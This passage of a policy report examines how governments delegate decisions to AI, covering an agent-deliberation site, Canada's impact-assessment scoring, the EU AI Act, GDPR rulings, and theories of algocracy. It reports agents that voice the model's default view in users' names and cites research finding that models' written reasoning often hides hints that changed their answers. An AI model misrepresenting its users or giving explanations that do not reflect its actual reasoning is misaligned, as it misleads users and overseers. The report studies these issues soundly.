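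*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of users, who don't have to be present. Each user's agent interviews them, keeps notes on the answers and then joins discussions on its own. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the proposed statements and may propose one itself. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and had held 140 deliberations.

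Low and colleagues compared the opinions within each discussion on a scale where 1 means that two texts have practically the same meaning. The average similarity was 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote from their notes and 0.649 for opinions they wrote after interviewing their users about the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough. In one discussion, however, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is".

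Longer notes about the user did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were expressing the language model's default view instead of the user's. If so, the agreement among the agents may come partly from the model they share rather than from the users, and no voting rule can correct for that.

Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written. Because they are usually absent when it acts, the site emails them each week about the recent action that another language model judges most likely to misrepresent them. If a user doesn't read the email, the agent's opinion stays in the discussion and still counts.

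## Canada's directive and the EU's AI Act: rules for public bodies that delegate

The researchers in these experiments could choose their own safeguards, but public bodies that delegate real decisions increasingly have to follow general rules. Canada's federal government has had such rules since 2019. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, then postponed most duties for public bodies until December 2027.

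### Whom the Canadian directive binds

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes from the Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees how Canadian departments manage their work. It applies when a department uses software to make, or help an official make, an administrative decision, meaning one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to software that shows an officer a score, summary or recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision and the software doesn't use machine learning. Launching an investigation into someone's conduct counts as an administrative decision, so the directive would probably cover a Canadian version of Amsterdam's welfare model. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, says the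 directive may also cover AI agents that delegate tasks or carry out transactions.

The directive does not cover software that only applies a clear legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, or software that helps officials brainstorm or draft documents. A Canadian department that wanted a chatbot to write regulations, as the US Department of Transportation did, would therefore not have to assess it first. However, the guide encourages departments to follow the directive voluntarily when AI supports policy decisions.

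The directive binds about 97 federal institutions. It does not bind the armed forces or the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes under its own statute. It also excludes national security systems, and systems from before April 2020 that departments have not significantly changed. Some of the excluded systems are large. According to Das and colleagues, the Revenue Agency's entry in Canada's AI register describes a tool that searches billions of historical records for fraudulent transactions.

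### How a questionnaire sets the level

Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score. Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions about risk:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, people served) | 10 | 22 |
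| System (what it does, who built it) | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm (for example, whether it can explain its output) | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover how the department reduces these risks, for instance whom it consulted and how people can challenge a decision. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%.

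Suppose a system that helps decide benefit claims has 98 risk points:

| | With 61 mitigation points | With 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 77 mitigation points | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Deduction from the risk score | None | 14.7 points |
| Final score | 98 | 83.3 |
| Share of 169 | 58% | 49% |
| Level | III | II |

A single mitigation point moves this system down a level. The deduction can also move a system out of Level IV if its score before the deduction is between 76% and about 88%.

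The level determines which safeguards the department must provide. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its April 2023 version, set these:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a decision | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General explanation published | Individual explanation with every refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
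| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person decides | A person decides |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

In the example, the extra point removes the requirements that a person make the final decision and that the deputy head, the department's most senior official, approve the system. That is hard to defend if the department earned its points mainly by protecting personal data, because data protection does not make a wrong refusal less harmful to the applicant.

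The points reflect value choices. Data questions carry slightly more weight than questions about impact, and points from different areas are added together. A system with the maximum for both decision and impact would have 60 points, or 36% of the total. To reach Level IV, it would still need about 68 of the other 109 points. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the correct one, so not knowing about a risk lowers the score. Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when they should know more.

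The Treasury Board revised the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes strengthened transparency, testing and monitoring, and the accountability of senior officials. The revision kept the four levels, and higher levels still require more peer review and human involvement. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a draft from November 2024, officials proposed giving notice at every level, telling people how officers had used the system's output, and recording complaints and cases in which staff overruled the system. Such records would help show whether human review works. The Allegheny researchers could study this only because the county opened its data. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on Canadian AI rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply with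 the directive.

### Compliance in Canada

Departments have published few assessments. Western News (2024) reported 18 in April 2024, five years after the directive took effect, and World Privacy Forum (2024) counted 22 that August. More have appeared since. The Government of Canada's open-data portal lists one from November 2025 for a model that helps assess applications to extend study permits.

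The AI register lists 409 systems, but this comparison exaggerates the shortfall. Das and colleagues found that 86% of the registered systems were for internal use, 39% were in production and about a fifth used personal information, so many probably make no decisions about anyone. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others need an assessment, because the entries contain little about how officials use the output. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in the register. The government compiled it partly from answers to parliamentary questions and requests for records, which suggests that the assessments alone did not give it complete information.

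Nearly half of the published assessments came from the immigration department, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, states that nobody had found the department in breach of the directive and that it received a perfect compliance score in the government's own management review. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* mentions reports that National Defence skipped required assessments in the directive's early years.

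Even a completed assessment may require little of a department. An employment insurance model identifies claims for which a recalculation would probably change nothing, so officers can concentrate on the others. In an assessment that predates the 2025 changes, the Government of Canada gave the model 30 risk points, made no deduction and placed it at Level I. The department therefore needed neither a peer review nor a public notice. The department makes random manual checks, but a claimant whose case the model wrongly sets aside may lose money without knowing that software was involved.

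### What the AI Act bans and restricts

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by use rather than by a point score. It bans some uses outright, which the Canadian directive does not do at any score. Since February 2025, neither public bodies nor companies may score people on their social behaviour or personality if this leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. Police may not use AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. They may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack.

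The act permits a longer list of high-risk uses under conditions. For public bodies, the most important are systems that help decide who qualifies for benefits or whether to reduce, stop or reclaim them. The list also includes systems used in school admissions, hiring, police work, and asylum and visa applications, and systems that help judges research and interpret the law. A supplier can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but not if the system profiles people. A system that scores individual benefit claimants therefore remains high-risk.

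The list has gaps similar to those in Canada's directive. The act's preamble states that administrative work by tax and customs authorities does not count as law enforcement, so a model that selects people for tax audits may not be high-risk. The list does not mention drafting regulations or choosing which research grants to cancel.

Public bodies that use a high-risk system will have four main duties:

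1. Human oversight. The supplier must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The public body must assign this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act mentions automation bias by name, but a public body does not have to prove before launch that its reviewers catch errors, as Green proposed.
2. Fundamental-rights assessment. Before first use, the public body must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom this may affect, what could harm them, who will oversee the system and what will happen if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It must send the results to the national supervisor, but does not need the supervisor's approval. In similar cases it may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the supplier.
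3. Registration. The public body must register its use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see.
4. Explanation. Someone who suffers a serious adverse decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

The right to an explanation goes further than the Dutch algorithm register because it concerns a person's own case. To use it, that person must first suspect that a high-risk system was involved. The act requires public bodies to tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them, but the right will be of little use where a body fails to do this.

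### When the EU duties start

The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026. In June, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them, according to Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the delay to pressure from industry and to doubts that the EU would have its guidance ready in time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the European Commission wanted the start date to depend on whether technical standards were available, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, insisted on fixed dates.

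| Rules | Start |
|---|---|
| Original bans, including social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on tools for making non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, including benefits, policing, migration and courts | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
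| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 |

The last date could matter most to people who depend on public services. An older system normally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must eventually comply even without such a change, but a city that starts scoring benefit claims in November 2027 could run the same system for almost three years before it has to comply. Public bodies therefore have a reason to launch systems early and avoid improvements large enough to make the rules apply sooner.

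### Automated decisions under data-protection law

Until the high-risk duties start, people in the EU rely mainly on older law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

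The obvious way around Article 22 is to have a person sign off on whatever the software suggests. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that people will repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

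The court examined the three parts of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, and the score had a significant effect because banks almost always refused a loan when it was low. The court therefore held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the woman would have had no effective remedy, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

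The same reasoning could apply to a public body that buys risk scores from a company and almost always follows them. It is harder to apply if a score only triggers an investigation, because courts would first have to decide whether being investigated affects a person as seriously as being refused a loan. It is also unclear how often officials must disagree with a score before they stop drawing "strongly" on it. An official who approves every suggestion would probably be drawing strongly on the score, but Allegheny's screeners probably would not, since they dismissed at least a fifth of the cases their tool had marked for investigation.

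In February 2025 the court added, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people can demand an understandable account of the procedure and principles that led to their result. A formula alone would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. A company that considers this information a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

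### Looser rules in the United States and Britain

The US rules for federal agencies come from two memoranda that the White House budget office, OMB, issued in April 2025. One covers buying AI and aims, among other things, to keep agencies from depending on a single supplier. The other sets minimum practices for high-impact uses. Agencies must test a system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor results, train staff, provide human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. Someone in the agency who did not work on the system must review the assessment.

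These practices cover only the narrow high-impact category. According to the US personnel office, software that screens job applications probably falls outside that category. The Canadian directive covers such software, and the EU lists it as high-risk.

The 2025 memorandum also requires less than the one it replaced. Under President Biden, agencies had to check for discrimination in systems that affect people's rights, notify people of adverse decisions and, where practicable, let them choose a human instead. The new memorandum dropped these specific duties, although anti-discrimination laws still apply.

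An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices by stating in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The second ground is broad, and the officer usually also has the job of promoting AI in the agency. The officer must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Limited pilots are exempt from the practices under certain conditions.

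Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. The gaps that Brookings found in the public record of safeguards date from the 2025 inventory. Some agencies may have completed the work before the deadline, but the public can't confirm this from the inventory.

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then loosened Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations have been allowed to make significant decisions entirely by software on almost any lawful basis, including a public body's official tasks. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other decisions, the organisation must inform people, let them comment, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result.

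The government presented the change as a way to use automation more widely while keeping safeguards. Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, opposed it while it was before parliament. Critics object that the new rules shift the responsibility for getting human involvement from the organisation to the individual. A public body used to need a specific justification to make a decision without a person involved, but now a claimant has to notice the decision, realise it may be wrong and ask for a person to look at it. This is hardest for people who are ill, in debt or unable to read English well, and they depend on public services more than most.

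The safeguards also apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement". When organisations judge whether there was, they must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and ministers can define the term further by regulation. Courts in Britain may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but do not have to follow it, so a public body there may find it easier to argue that a brief check by an official was enough.

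### Whether assessments change or stop systems

There is little evidence that impact assessments stop harmful systems. Amsterdam's welfare model passed the city's assessments, and only the pilot revealed the reversed bias, which no assessment on paper could have shown. Canada lets departments run such pilots but treats them as real use, so departments must complete the assessment first.

Assessments may still improve a system before launch by making staff ask whom it could harm and how people can complain. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) ran pilots of a fundamental-rights assessment for algorithms and found that public bodies strongly need to share their experience, especially when several municipalities use the same algorithm. The pilot report also recommended clarifying how this assessment relates to the many other risk and compliance assessments. If each municipality fills in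 several overlapping forms for the same product, staff will repeat answers when they could be testing the product on local people.

Self-assessment has a weakness: the officials who want a system also answer the questions about its risks. In Canada, the Treasury Board's staff oversee compliance and offer advice, but departments don't have to work with them on an assessment, and the World Privacy Forum found that the quality of assessments varies. Systems at Level II or above also need peer review, which adds an outside opinion, but the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows the reviewer to come from another government body or a private vendor, and a vendor may hope for more work from the department.

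The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), a rare independent audit, found that the province had not enforced some of its requirements for AI systems. Of 20 approved suppliers of software that writes doctors' notes, five had not submitted the required security and privacy assessments when officials approved them. The province's AI directive required representative data, but the test sample for a facial recognition system that verifies identity was too small and did not represent Ontario's population. Ontario's rules are separate from the federal directive, so these failures don't show how often federal departments break theirs. A similar audit of the federal scheme would be useful.

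The consequences of a breach also differ:

| | Who checks the public body | What can happen on breach |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive | Treasury Board staff; peer reviewers from Level II | Internal measures decided by the Treasury Board |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | National supervisors | Orders to correct or withdraw a system; each country decides whether public bodies can be fined |
| GDPR | Data-protection regulators and courts | Orders and compensation; each country decides whether public bodies can be fined |
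| US memoranda | The agency itself, which reports to OMB | The agency must stop using the system |
| British rules | The data-protection regulator and courts | Orders, fines and compensation |

The Canadian entry describes the 2023 version of the directive. The draft revision of November 2024 contained no section on consequences. The AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of listed duties, but the list omits the fundamental-rights assessment. Member states have to decide how to penalise a public body that skips the assessment. In Britain, the regulator has generally reprimanded public bodies rather than fining them since 2022, because fines take money from public services.

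For an affected person, it matters most whether a court will hear the complaint. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man refused a Canadian work permit objected to the immigration department's use of Chinook, a software tool for processing applications. The Federal Court held that the refusal would stand if it was reasonable, whether or not officials had used AI. A person can win in Canada if the reasons for a decision are poor, but may gain nothing by showing that the software behind it was unreliable. The Dutch claimants in the SyRI case, who relied on a human right that binds the state, could challenge the system itself.

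## Proposals for limits and public control

Canada's directive and the EU's AI Act mostly set rules for how public bodies delegate decisions. Political theorists disagree about whether they should delegate them at all, and several have proposed stricter limits or more public control than current law provides.

### The case for rule by AI

A technocracy is a government in which technical experts hold power. Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, imagines replacing the experts with AI that designs and carries out policies while people choose the goals. The argument has three premises:

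1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find out what those are.
2. It should carry out the policies that serve those values best.
3. In some areas of science, engineering, economics and social policy, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out such policies.

Sætra provisionally concludes that AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. To set technical doubts aside, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and limits, and it returns policies. It has clearly outperformed human experts in rigorous tests and made no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons.

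The first premise requires people to settle their values very precisely before the machine starts. The designers of the AI Economist simulation had to give the tax-setter a formula for trading output against equality, and a public that said only that it valued both would not have supplied one. People also often learn what they think of a trade-off only when they see who loses from it. Sætra accepts that technical questions are political too and wants the public to help design algorithms, as people did in WeBuildAI, a project that allocated food donations.

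The second premise leaves out how a society reaches its decisions. Claimants could have a right to a hearing even if a benefits office would make fewer errors without hearing from them. Sætra could count that right among the society's values, but then the machine couldn't produce the best policy alone, because people having a say is part of what makes a policy best.

Sætra asks readers to assume the third premise and says the paper's argument fails without it. AI is far more capable than it was in 2020, which makes the assumption less far-fetched, but it is still hard to give a real system the tests that the box had passed. A city can try out adjustable speed limits, one of Sætra's examples, and count the accidents, but a country can't run a pension reform twice, and the results may take decades to appear.

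Sætra also answers five objections to delegating political decisions to AI. Some people may need politics to live well, or may reject a government they have no part in, but they would still debate values, and few citizens influence the details of policy now. A rule that only moral beings can make decisions affecting human wellbeing would also rule out brake assistance in cars. Politicians may not be able to follow an AI system's reasoning, but they already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and they can also judge the system by its results. The system's makers or a human council could take responsibility for what it does.

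The council is the weakest part of this defence. If its members can't follow the system's reasoning, they depend on measured results, and someone has to choose what to measure. Sætra adds that any real system would need supervision and a backup, partly because the pandemic disrupted many models trained on normal behaviour, and partly because companies build AI for profit. These conditions make the proposal very different from the magical box. Innerarity (2025), in *Governance of Algorithms*, thinks it unlikely that algorithms could take over the whole political process with the promised efficiency or the necessary legitimacy. Sætra's essay may be more useful as a challenge to people who value human involvement in politics. A University of Oslo page on the work reports Sætra's view that they may need to find stronger arguments for it.

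### Danaher's objection

Danaher offers such an argument in *The Threat of Algocracy*, and it applies even if the box's policies are good. He builds on the work of the philosopher David Estlund on rule by people who know best. Estlund argues that someone can be right about a decision without having any right to make it. Stone and Mittelstadt complain that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with political philosophy, but Danaher does engage with it.

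An algocracy, in Danaher's sense, is a system in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do. In an Amazon warehouse, for example, software assigns each item to any shelf with space. The workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the software's directions. Danaher fears that citizens will end up in the same position. Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder and so threatens legitimacy.

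Danaher argues that people need to know more than a system's general purpose. Taxpayers who know only that a system looks for likely tax evaders can't question the factors it uses. They don't need to understand every line of code, but even a moderate understanding is hard to achieve because companies and agencies keep systems secret, machine learning produces rules that its own developers struggle to interpret, and each new algorithm depends on many older ones.

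Danaher does not want to dismantle these systems, because they can improve tax collection and might reduce officials' unconscious bias. But the ways of keeping people involved all seem inadequate. Human review fails if nobody can understand the system, and if only experts can, they become the new rulers. Citizens could have their own AI assistants, but citizens would then depend on whoever built the assistants and might simply follow the assistants' instructions.

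AI assistants have become common since Danaher published this in 2016. A claimant can now give a chatbot a refusal letter and ask which points to challenge. This helps claimants understand decisions, but a chatbot can't explain a score if the agency withholds the data behind it. In the Dutch and American cases, people didn't know how decisions were made largely because an agency had kept its methods secret. Such secrecy is the easiest of Danaher's three obstacles for a court or legislature to remove.

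Understanding a system is also different from having a say in it. Anyone can download Community Notes' formula and rerun it, but contributors have no vote on its thresholds. People can vote on a pension reform without following the actuaries' calculations. When people can have only one of the two, the right to change a system probably matters more than fully understanding it.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, suggests that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to breaches of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties as officials do, so Volkov thinks critics need a new basis for their objection. One possible basis is the duties of the people who choose to use the system. Judge McMahon took this approach in the humanities grants case when she treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's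 own.

### Lessons from administrative law

Legislatures have long delegated power to agencies that know more than legislators do and may pursue different aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests adapting administrative law, which controls those agencies, for cases where AI helps govern AI, such as deciding when a new model needs a full safety evaluation. These cases are narrower than public decisions in general, but administrative law developed to control agencies such as those that run benefits and write safety rules, so its lessons should also apply when those agencies delegate decisions to AI.

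In American law, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must explicitly authorize the agency to settle any major question. The agency must then invite public comment and give reasons for its actions. Caputo proposes similar limits on AI. People would define the task and reserve some questions for themselves, such as the military use of autonomous AI. The system would have to follow set procedures, take public comments into account and explain its decisions. An accountable person might still have to accept or reject the result.

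For a benefits office, "reduce fraud fairly" would be a poor principle because the office could claim that almost any system follows it. A better one would be "catch as many wrong claims as possible, but investigate no more than four honest households for each one caught". This states the political choice in terms that voters can read and a court can enforce. In the invented example at the start of this report, the strict threshold meets the limit, with 3.2 honest households investigated for each wrong claim caught, while the loose threshold exceeds it, with 7.8.

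American courts have not required such precision. The Supreme Court last struck down a law for lacking an intelligible principle in the 1930s, and it has accepted instructions as vague as regulating in the public interest. If courts were as lenient with AI, the rule would restrain very little. The requirement for major questions is stronger, but someone still has to decide which questions are major. Public comment would also use up some of the time that agencies hope to save.

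The duty to give reasons is the hardest to transfer. Courts judge an agency's action on the reasons it gave at the time, and can compare those reasons with its files. In the grants case, lawyers could also question officials under oath. A language model's explanation is more generated text, and may not describe what produced the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%.

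Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings and reasoning will eventually give people more insight than they have into a human agency. Anyone with access to a model can already do a simpler test by changing one fact and rerunning the model, which no court can do with an official. Suppose a model answers "Yes, this is DEI" in 95 of 100 runs for a grant about Chinese American veterans, and in 10 of 100 when the summary no longer mentions their ethnicity. Ethnicity has then influenced the answer, whatever reason the model gives.

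A model's stated reasons are useful as claims to test, but they can't replace the agency's own. An official who adopts the model's decision should have to give and defend their own reasons. This requirement leaves power with the people who write the instruction and the judges who enforce it, but it takes up some of the staff time that delegation was supposed to save.

### Decisions that only people may make

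Some theorists argue that certain decisions should never be delegated to AI. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, call these the "non-delegable core". It covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that a human must take part in making each of these decisions and answer for it, and that supervising from a distance or checking the output afterwards is not enough.

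Engin and colleagues expect this rule to matter more as AI improves, because the better a system performs, the harder it is for an official to justify disagreeing with it. They cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people automated demands to repay benefits. The government gradually removed human review, hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a royal commission to establish who was accountable. Robodebt relied on a crude calculation that spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so it went wrong without advanced AI.

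Engin and colleagues argue that people can't satisfy the rule by writing a system's instructions, because the core consists of decisions that instructions can't fully cover. They also reject using one AI system to check another, because no person answers for the result. They concede that a well-designed system may be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect. They argue that this improves its outputs but still leaves no one who can bear responsibility for them.

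The claim that the accountable person must be present is the weak point in Engin and colleagues' argument. They describe the older system of government as one in which a minister took responsibility for every decision made under their authority, yet ministers never saw most of those decisions. If a minister can answer for a clerk's decision without seeing it, it is not obvious why the minister can't do the same for software. One possible reply is that the clerk could also have refused an unlawful order or noticed an unusual case. Human presence would then be a second safeguard, worth having only if the person exercises judgment.

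Officials who are required to review a system's recommendations often do not question them. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* cites a Polish system that recommended how to allocate employment resources. Clerks were supposed to review its recommendations but questioned fewer than 1% of them. Some of that agreement may have been justified, but requiring a human decision does little if the human almost never departs from the recommendation.

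Software that screens cases or drafts texts can also leave people with little real control over core decisions without breaking a rule that reserves those decisions for them, because a person still decides every case the software selects and signs every text it drafts. An office that screens cases with software could limit the damage by giving staff a random sample of the cases it passed over. A judge who uses a model's draft could record a provisional view before reading it, although a busy judge might soon treat that as a formality.

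Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in each field for others to work out. A legislature seems the right body to draw it, because an agency that wants to automate has a reason to describe its decisions as routine. But the four criteria are broad enough to cover taxes, parking fines and benefit refusals, which all involve coercion or rights. If a country made a million such decisions a year and a person spent half an hour on each, it would need about 310 full-time staff. A boundary that required fewer staff would let software grant benefits but leave refusals to people. That would still not protect applicants whom the software puts at the back of the queue.

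No social media platform could have a person decide on every post, so Engin and colleagues instead propose an institution that monitors the overall pattern of decisions and has the power to correct it. A single removal may matter little, but millions of similar ones can narrow public debate. The Oversight Board can see some of these patterns, but it can't compel Meta to change a system.

### Asking officials to justify the whole system

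Many laws try to make algorithms accountable by requiring explanations of their results. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that the usual explanations give citizens less power than they appear to. One kind, the counterfactual explanation, identifies what would have changed the decision. Another describes how the model works and how much each factor contributed. Pamuk wants a third kind, a justification of the system as a whole.

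Suppose the invented benefits office flags a tenant who has moved house three times:

| Explanation | What the office might tell people | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | If you had moved only once, we would not have flagged your claim | Why moving should count |
| Transparency about the model | Your moves added 12 points to your score of 71 | Whether 71 is a sensible place for the threshold |
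| System-level justification | We expect to investigate 380 honest households to catch 120 wrong claims, tenants will bear most of this, and here is why we accept that | How this tenant's score came about |

Pamuk accepts that a counterfactual helps people get what they want, but she argues that it also gives the state power over how they live. If a child-welfare system told parents that they could keep their child by moving house or getting treatment, they would have little choice but to obey, and they could not ask whether the advice made sense. Their compliance would also make the system's predictions look more accurate, which would make reform harder.

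She objects to transparency because most people can't use the information. Developers often explain a complex model by building a simpler one that imitates it, but the simpler model may be misleading. Officials then need specialists, often from the company that sold the system, to interpret the results. These unelected specialists gain influence over both the government and the public.

For a system-level justification, the officials who bought and use the system would have to explain in public why they set it up, what they set it to optimise and who gains or loses from it. Parliaments, public hearings, journalists and protesters could then challenge them. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* similarly supports shifting the focus from whether a system violates individual rights to the policy it carries out. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic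 Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that critics can learn little about what happens to people from a system's statistical properties, and have to look at the organisation using it.

Pamuk's most successful example is the algorithm that set British school-leavers' grades in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled their exams. It combined each school's past results with teachers' rankings of their pupils, without using machine learning. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost most. The government explained that it wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years, which let the public connect the unfair results to a deliberate choice. After protests, the government dropped the algorithm's grades, and the head of the exam regulator and the education department's top civil servant both left their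 posts.

Such a success is hard to repeat. Hundreds of thousands of families got their results on the same day and could compare them with teachers' predictions, whereas people whom a welfare system flags are scattered and may not know about one another. The public also relied on outside experts, who used the regulator's technical report to show that small classes, which are more common in private schools, had largely kept their teachers' more generous grades. Pamuk is right that publishing such a report is not enough, but the protesters' case would have been weaker without it.

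Political scrutiny protects people least when they have few allies. Pamuk discusses "Catch and Revoke", a US policy announced in March 2025 under which the State Department uses AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. She cites a count of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. Pamuk would require officials to explain how they defined support for terrorism and how many wrongful revocations they would accept. But foreign students can't vote, and a government might gain support at home by openly defending a harsh policy. The students would still need courts and individual explanations, as would the tenant in the table if an outdated register listed a move that never happened. Pamuk presents her proposal as an addition to legal challenges and admits that it works only where an engaged public can punish officials.

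### Equality duties and democratic utilities

Pamuk leaves the standard of fairness to political debate. Josh Simons, a political theorist who worked at Facebook and was later elected to the British parliament, proposes a legal starting point for that debate in *Algorithms for the People* (2023). The test in ordinary discrimination law is often whether an organisation treated someone worse because of race or sex. A model can pass that test and still accurately reproduce old inequalities. Simons would therefore give organisations a positive duty to show that their systems support people's standing as equal citizens. He holds that "political equality is political all the way down" (quoted in Boston Review, 2024), so no formula can define what the duty requires.

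Britain already has a weaker duty of this kind. Public bodies must pay "due regard" to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken this duty by using facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret. Ed Bridges, who brought the case, did not have to prove that the software was biased, because the police had a duty to find out. The duty led to tests, published in 2023, which found no significant difference between groups at the threshold the police used, but more false matches for Black people at lower thresholds.

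An equality duty gives courts more power over public bodies and obliges those bodies to pay for testing, but it does not settle what to do with the results. Amsterdam wanted to treat people equally and still had to choose between conflicting measures of fairness. Correcting a gap may also require a public body to treat groups differently in the model, as Amsterdam did when it reweighted its data. Some courts and governments regard that as discrimination in itself. In April 2025, President Trump ordered US agencies to stop enforcing, as far as the law allowed, rules against policies that are neutral in form but harm one group more.

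Simons proposes treating Facebook and Google as "democratic utilities". Regulators control private water companies because people depend on them, and Simons argues that people depend on large platforms in a similar way for news and public debate. The companies would keep running their services, but they would have to justify the goals of their ranking systems to a regulator and give citizens a part in setting those goals. Unlike the Oversight Board, the regulator and citizens could influence the formula that determines whether a comment counts as much as one like or fifteen.

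A government with influence over ranking could use it to help itself. Simons wants public participation partly to prevent this, but ministers would probably still appoint the regulator. In the United States, the Constitution is another obstacle. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court majority described a platform's selection and ordering of posts according to its own standards as protected expression. The majority left open whether this covers a feed that merely follows users' behaviour. Regulating Facebook as a utility could also make its dominance permanent, whereas stronger competition might give users alternatives.

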